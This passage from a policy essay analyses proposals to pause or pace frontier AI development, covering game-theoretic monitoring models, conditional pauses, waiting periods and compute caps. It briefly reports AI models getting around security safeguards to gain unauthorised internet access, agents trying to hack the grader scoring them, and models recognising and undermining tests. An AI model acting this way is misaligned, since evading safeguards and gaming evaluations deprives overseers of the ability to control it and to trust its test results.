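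Each country would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses. In Gan's example, a country gets 1 point for surviving, and strategic control is worth 4 more. The two countries split those 4 points equally in an open race or under an agreement. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5 points.

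| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, both countries advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 unless inspectors catch it in time, in which case its rival restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

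That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how long they have to react. If the monitoring would turn up a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Halving the time to react therefore doubles the monitoring the countries need. But neither will pay more for it than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Let C be the payoff from cooperating, R from racing and T from successful cheating, and let c be the cost of each unit of m. The agreement can hold if

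ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / c.

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring that a country will pay for. Gan sets c at 27, so the countries need at least 6.9 months to react.

They have 12 months at first, but the time shrinks because Gan assumes that both keep installing chips during the pause and double their computing power every six months. The follower stays just as far behind, but if it starts cheating later, it has more chips to cheat with and catches up sooner.

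| Month of the pause | Months for a cheating follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the countries from ever reaching an agreement. If a country needs two months to restart after a discovery, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check this too, cooperation extends to month 25.5.

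These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence. The follower is also very weak. Its own research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would, so it depends on copying. If it had half of the leader's compute and kept pace through its own research, it would catch up in six months and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a government that calculates this way, but one that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

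The explanation for why the time shrinks is more reliable than the dates. As long as both sides add chips, a pause gets harder to police, even if nobody cheats and the visible gap stays the same. In Gan's model, a treaty that froze the number of chips would keep the time from shrinking further. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips but letting factories keep making them.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online conversation from 2026, includes a similar estimate that is not based on a model. In it, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs doubts that governments could stop new training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. The contributor argues that secret AI is useful every day, whereas a secret nuclear weapon does little for its owner until others know about it. The contributor also thinks that politics would make a pause almost impossible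 to lift. Both predictions could come true if honest developers kept following the rules while others ignored them, but such a pause would not prevent superintelligence and so would not have the effect of a ban.

### Would AI leap ahead after a restart?

In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the model also suggests how much this overhang could speed up progress after a restart. Without a pause, developers take 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, as in Gan's earlier model. If they pause at the beginning of that period and then go at full speed, they need less than 18 months after the restart.

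| Length of pause | Time to cover the stretch afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

The overhang therefore cancels more than half of a one-year pause. It also makes the most dangerous period pass faster, which Nora Belrose feared in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thought almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from very fast progress, because people would have no time to notice and correct a problem.

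In Gan's model, though, a pause by both countries still lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 80% in a race to 27% after a 12-month pause and 7% after a 24-month pause. The risk falls because safety research continues during the pause and its results protect every later system. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If both countries finish, the risk is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% in a race.

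Governments could also prevent the jump by limiting how fast developers use the accumulated chips. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a two-year pause could end with a run 25 times the size of the last one. If regulators capped the size of runs and raised the cap fivefold a year, runs would grow no faster than they did before the pause. Belrose expected governments to lift a pause haphazardly, and she may well be right. A careful restart would also require inspectors to stay for years after the pause ended.

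### Would China stop too?

When American company heads called for slower development in September 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the idea, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing associated the calls with a "Cold War playbook".

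This is only weak evidence about how China would respond to an offer of a mutual halt. Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. A Chinese official could object to that sentence and still be willing to negotiate. At the end of April, two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had joined a discussion of AI's dangers that Senator Sanders hosted on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, noted a report the following week that both governments were considering AI as a topic for a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Agreeing to talk about AI is still much less than agreeing to allow inspectors into military data centres.

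*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to dispute the claim that racing is in each country's interest whatever the other does. People who say that rivals would keep developing AI during a pause usually assume this claim is true. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but readers can check the mathematics themselves.

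Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to build superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses to make its work safe may still win, without that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that paused is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses K.

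If two equally strong states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. With the researchers' setting for low uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K), where K is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. This is less than 0.5 when K is above about 1.6, so a government that considered a catastrophe at least that bad would keep to a mutual pause.

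When K is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game has two stable outcomes, a mutual pause and a mutual race. Trust is a problem in this range because a government that expects its rival to race would rather race too. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing. A rival with a 10% chance of winning at equal effort can raise it to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it may accept a risk that the leader would not.

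The researchers see growing public and political concern since 2023 as a sign that governments now expect a catastrophe to do more harm. But Trump's refusal shows that concern among voters and scientists does not automatically become government policy. The game also leaves out secret cheating, the central problem in Gan's model. In the game, a wide lead gives the lagging country more reason to race, whereas in Gan's model it gives the leader more time to catch the other country cheating.

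### Is a pause easier to agree than a ban?

The states in this game stop only until their work is safe, and one of them can still win. A small change to the game gives a rough comparison with a permanent ban, which Roussel and colleagues do not analyse.

Under a ban, an honest state never gets superintelligence. Let b be the value it puts on the world staying as it is, on the same scale. A state that cheats has no competitor, so suppose it is certain to build superintelligence eventually. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.15K, so a state stays honest only if K is at least (0.85 − b)/0.15.

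If a government values the present world no more than losing the race, b is 0 and a ban requires a K of at least 5.7. If it values the present world as much as an even chance of a safe victory, b is 0.5 and the minimum K for a ban is 2.3. For a pause, a K of 1.6 is enough. A ban would be at least as easy to keep as a pause only for a government with a b above roughly 0.6.

Governments that want superintelligence eventually should find a pause easier to agree to than a ban, because a pause would only delay it. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing suggests that both want it. A government that mostly fears what AI would do to its own society might find a ban just as attractive. A pause also loses its advantage if governments expect it never to end.

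The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he believes safety requires. He was responding to Amodei, who thinks pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

A country that paused alone would have limited time for talks. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Gan's model, the leader has a 12-month lead, and pausing for that long lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29%, compared with 27% for a mutual pause. But the 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's own estimate, so it is not independent support for the project's plan. The leader would also have no lead left to respond to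 cheating by the end of the pause. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 gave negotiators almost three years, and they still had no treaty when it collapsed. If AI talks took as long, the leader would have to restart development well before they finished.

### Would enforcement take a surveillance state?

Some opponents accept that governments could enforce a halt but object to the power it would give them. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. His proposal would let companies keep developing specialised models and selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Hendrycks said that he had once preferred narrow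 technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years.

Belrose made a broader version of the objection in 2023. She thought a global pause would need something like a global government, and that this would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She also feared that countries under a pause might go to war to stop others from advancing.

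Hodak's phrase poorly describes how a pause on the biggest training runs would begin. Inspectors would visit large data centres, count chips and read training code, much as they already inspect nuclear plants. Few private citizens own enough chips to reach the limit of 16 H100s. But his description would become more accurate as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this monitoring and are certain that it would be wrong.

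Restricting research could spare governments from having to monitor ever more machines, but they would then have to monitor researchers. Scher's list of ways to do this includes interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on work computers. These methods would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, far fewer than in a surveillance state, but could intrude severely on their lives. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

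Scher and colleagues answer the charge that a halt would be authoritarian by warning that, without one, a company might build superintelligence that obeys its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to someone who wants development to continue and worries about concentrated power, but a weaker one to someone who expects AI to remain in many hands. It also gives no reason to prefer a pause to a ban, since either would prevent that outcome while it lasted.

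Those who call a pause a ban are right that the two need much the same enforcement on any given day. Peter Barnett goes further, saying that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. This weakens the surveillance objection to pauses in particular, because the objection also applies to strict pacing. Total surveillance still depends on how long the restrictions last, and a pause of a few months could avoid monitoring researchers altogether.

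An end date does not guarantee that the surveillance will end with the pause. Inspectors would have to stay if regulators raised the limits gradually or approved each new system. Legislators could give the powers to watch researchers their own expiry date, separate from the rules for data centres.

### Does an end date invite cheating?

In Gan's model, a trailing country that starts to cheat in the last four months or so of a 36-month pause cannot pass the leader before both are free to resume. The temptation to overtake the leader therefore disappears near the end of the pause, even though rivals have little time left to punish cheating. If the whole pause lasts less than 12 months, the trailing country cannot pass the leader even by cheating from the first day, whether or not inspectors notice.

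Cheating could still be worthwhile in other ways. A follower that began cheating four months before the pause ended could erase most or all of its rival's lead by the restart. It might also build something dangerous without overtaking anyone. Gan's payoffs do not cover every such case. They also do not help when two countries have equal ability, because the one that cheats moves ahead at once.

Companies could legally prepare for the restart by writing code, buying chips and hiring people for the first large run. Finke notes that governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. Finke also notes that a known end date would give lobbyists on every side a date to focus their efforts on.

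Some of the best tools for enforcing a short pause would also not be ready in time. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews quickly, but checking how chips are used still needs a lot of research. They could begin that research now, before deciding whether to pause.

On Gan's baseline numbers, an 18-month pause would end before cooperation broke down, while the five-year pause in *Plan A* would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or other help to last. The advantages of a short pause depend on governments believing the end date. If they expect renewal, a country that cheats in month 17 can expect many more months to overtake its rival. The pause then gives both countries the same reasons to cheat as a ban would, even if legislators let it lapse on time.

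## Could a slower pace, or a halt triggered by evidence, replace a pause?

People who reject both a pause and a ban usually suggest either slowing development or stopping it only when tests show that a model is dangerous. Both options appeal to people largely because companies can keep working, at least at first.

### Stopping when a model crosses a line

A conditional pause begins when a model reaches a level of ability that evaluators have defined in advance as dangerous. It ends when the developer shows that it has dealt with the danger. A conditional prohibition ends the same way, but a conditional pause starts later and might never start.

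One participant in the 2023 debate illustrated a halt triggered by evidence with a test of whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running without human help. Evaluators would split this task into subtasks. Once a company's model could do 80% of them with 80% reliability, the company would have to stop improving its models until it could show they would not cause the harm in question.

The participant preferred a halt triggered by evidence to a fixed limit such as "nothing more powerful than GPT-4". As with any late pause, safety researchers would have stronger models to study. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, so the public might support a longer halt. Legislators would find such a halt easier to pass, because no company would have to give up something it was already doing. A supporter of a moratorium replied that laws and treaties take years and that governments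 should start at once. The supporter did not much mind making the halt conditional, and expected the remaining alarms to go off in less than two years anyway.

The prediction about public support has held up fairly well, since many more people in the industry wanted restraint after the Hugging Face attack than in 2023. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had written conditional pauses into their safety policies. Each promised to stop if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and each would judge for itself whether that had happened.

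In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI developers to build a shared way to slow down or temporarily pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The arrangement would bind Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic did not propose using it yet.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei's own proposal that month, was milder. It called for outside testers to check powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aeroplane. The company could still train its next model, so this would not be a conditional pause on development. Amodei added that stricter rules might become necessary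 if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

Evidence has triggered at least one further halt since the Hugging Face attack. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This shows a company will sometimes stop when it sees a problem. But the trigger was an incident, whereas a test is supposed to give warning before anything goes wrong.

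### How the trigger can fail

Under a closely related scheme, "safety-case-based pacing", a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it has to halt development until it has addressed the auditors' concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, argues that auditors would probably approve dangerous models, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies and investors pressed them to let the work continue, and companies would then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

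Models can also undermine the tests, and they often recognise when they are being tested. Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. A threshold of 80% of subtasks is useful only if the model performs as well as it can and the score is accurate. In 2023, the participant who proposed that threshold considered that companies, rather than models, might game the tests, but did not expect much of this in the short term.

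Even a perfect test could trigger the halt too late. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is a bad idea if the brakes are weaker than expected. If evaluators test a company's models every three months and progress becomes twice as fast, the company can get twice as far past the threshold before the next test. This is a practical concern because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) has a similar worry about bills that rely on regular reports, because a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

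Waiting for a trigger causes other problems. While development continues, a thief could steal a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to deploy, or the methods for building one. Rival countries have little reason to believe each other's promises to stop later, and they may have only weeks to negotiate once the trigger is met. If dangerous behaviour in a hacking test can halt development, companies also have a reason to run fewer of those tests.

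A conditional pause could also last too long, though Westover considers this a smaller problem. It would be difficult to end, like any other halt that depends on evidence of safety.

These objections are strongest against governments that would do nothing until a trigger is met. Westover would still assess risk, but would slow development first. In Westover's view, the Hugging Face attack and several security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Anyone who agrees should conclude that a well-designed conditional pause would have started by now, so for them the choice between a conditional and an immediate pause hardly matters.

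### Amodei's plan, and why he rejects a pause

Pacing can begin before a model fails a test. Leicht prefers it to a pause because he thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He also distinguishes pacing from safety regulation. A government could slow AI down to give legislators and cyber defenders time to react, without telling companies how to make AI safe. He thinks this might even suit people who want rapid progress, because politicians who feel overwhelmed are more likely to take control of the industry.

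Amodei's three-step plan of September 2026 combines slower progress with safety requirements. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

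At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

These are mainly reasons to think a pause undesirable, and the first is much weaker against a pause that China joins. On feasibility, a slowdown needs many of the same checks as a pause. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit short of switching off the chips requires auditors to know what companies use them for. Otherwise a company can obey the limit on some chips and ignore it on others. If rivals could never trust each other's reports, both Amodei's third step and a mutual pause would fail.

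A country risks less by slowing down modestly on its own than by pausing on its own. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and may lose little or no speed overall by pacing. A slowdown in America would probably slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But a short American pause would have the same effect, so this argument doesn't clearly favour pacing over a pause.

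Amodei's November essay also proposes a law with five elements, summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. Finally, the law would block models at certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in Amodei's words (quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay, 2026).

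The last element is a conditional pause, because a company that reached a threshold without good enough safeguards would have to stop. Amodei therefore opposes a general halt but supports a law that could halt the most advanced work at any company.

Amodei has also delayed pre-training of the next model at his own company, Anthropic, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Parekh reports that Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. The training delay is itself a very small pause, since it covers one training run at one company.

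### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Once AI companies finish training a model, they can immediately use it to help develop the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would interrupt this recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Its researchers would keep using the previous model. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

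Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It can still use the new model for safety and security research during those two weeks, which should help that research keep up.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waiting periods would delay two milestones: AI that matches top human researchers and fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures in the table come from Lifland.

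| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second milestone is delayed more because the delays accumulate. Each generation of AI arrives later, and then there is another wait before it can help with the next.

For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. He calls this assumption generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could presumably use many small upgrades without waiting, and the real delay would be shorter. The 14-day figures assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland stresses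 that they are highly uncertain.

By the same method, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, the company will have better methods than it had in November, and it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

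Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for the date on which Anthropic can sell its next model, but if it delays dangerous capabilities by only days, Anthropic has given up very little of its position in the longer race. Its share price rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have feared a large loss. Neither the length of the delay nor the share price measures what Anthropic's security and alignment staff might achieve in six weeks, which was the stated purpose.

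Olle Häggström, who had criticized Bostrom's timing model, found the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and even that total assumes no progress happens during the waits. The AI Futures Project's estimate is lower, at about four weeks, probably because researchers can keep working with older models.

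Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting period unless competitors have to do the same. In Häggström's view, someone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would answer that he can make the risk very small, so the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous Anthropic's work is.

Westover would like a much longer lag of six months. Another of Westover's options is to forbid companies from doing AI research with any model made after January 2026. That rule would become stricter every year, as the permitted models fell further behind the best one available.

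### Capping the compute for AI research

A government could also limit how much of its compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything they run on their chips, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then move compute from capability research to customers and safety. An invented company might change its allocation like this:

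| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

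A simple calculation shows why the delay might be about that long. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute leaves that research with a little less than a quarter of the compute it had. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's model of a pause, capability research will regain its original amount of compute after about twelve and a half months. A cap on the share therefore delays progress only once. To keep progress slow, regulators would have to lower the percentage every year or cap the absolute amount.

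How much a cap slows research also depends on how much researchers need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If compute fell from 64 units to 15 and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 52% of its earlier speed. But AI models now do part of the labour, and they would run on the capped compute too. If all the labour shrank in proportion to compute, progress would slow to about 23%. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share was below half because extra compute explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed for, which strengthens the case for a cap.

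Leicht thinks companies could evade such limits fairly easily. They could, for example, describe capability research as safety research, or train new models on conversations they had counted as customer service. The proposal partly addresses this by counting work that improves both safety and capabilities as capability research, along with customer conversations that feed into training. This makes the rule harder to exploit, but it would also restrict a good deal of alignment research, because alignment and capability research overlap so much.

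The auditing would have to be very good. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method could not verify a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed.

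Safety research could take its compute from customers instead of capability research, which would leave the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the main example in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of service to customers. So when customers will tolerate only a limited loss, slowing capability research adds almost nothing. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and in Gan's other model, a one-year pause lowered the same 75% to 8%, although the loss of service to customers may have differed between the two cases.

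Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They would combine the two because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting effects. Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill in December 2026 that would impose both from April 2027. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. The group supports the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

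### Limits that rise when safeguards improve

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the day Amodei published his essay. They suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

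Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If the words that actually follow have a typical probability of one in eight, the model's perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Regulators could calculate perplexity for any language model whose probabilities they could see.

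Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This seems likely, because rewarding a model for completing long tasks can make it a far better hacker without making it any better at predicting text. A company at the limit could keep improving its models this way, but it would rely more heavily on rewards, which are often poor proxies for what the developers want.

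With a better measure, companies under such a limit might pause repeatedly or never, depending on how quickly they could show that their safeguards were adequate. A company that took four months to get from one limit to the next, and started its safety work at the beginning of that time, would pause only if it needed more than four months to show that its safeguards were adequate.

| Time needed to show adequate safeguards | Halt at each limit | Time from one limit to the next |
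|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 4 months |
| 9 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Nobody can show it | No end | The company goes no further |

In the first case, development never stops. In the second, the rule produces a series of five-month pauses, although people might still call it pacing. In the third, the rule has become a conditional prohibition at that level of capability. If researchers needed the finished model before they could start their safety work, even the first company would have to stop for three months at every limit.

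Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control, which suggests that they would accept the third outcome. Anyone who opposes a pause because nobody can prove AI safe should object to their limits for the same reason. A waiting period avoids this problem because it expires regardless of what anyone has shown about safety, but it can also expire before the company has fixed a dangerous fault.

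Pacing can replace a pause for someone who thinks safety work is only a few months behind. Several of these measures would provide that much time while letting companies keep studying and selling their models. But pacing is not a substitute for someone who agrees with Lifland that making the risk very small will take many years. Lifland sees even the estimated one-year delay from a compute cap mainly as time to negotiate something stronger.

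### Should AI companies set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's September plan mainly because of who wrote it. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, Amodei asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests it already uses, and could revise his proposals whenever they got in the company's way.

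Karpf is especially sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with pay. Evaluators who are paid as much as the AI companies' engineers, by the companies or their funders, would depend on the people they are supposed to check, while evaluators who earn a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

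Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He wants the law to require testing and give the government power to block training. States would be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees with him about state laws and liability. But Mowshowitz considers the safety standards that Anthropic holds up as an example to others "woefully inadequate". A law based on those standards would hold companies only to a low standard.

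Companies have a role that governments cannot easily fill, because they know how their models work and can act within days, while legislators take months or years. An early voluntary slowdown also lets auditors practise before a law depends on them. But a company's own interests may bias its decision to start again. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress on safety to train its next model.
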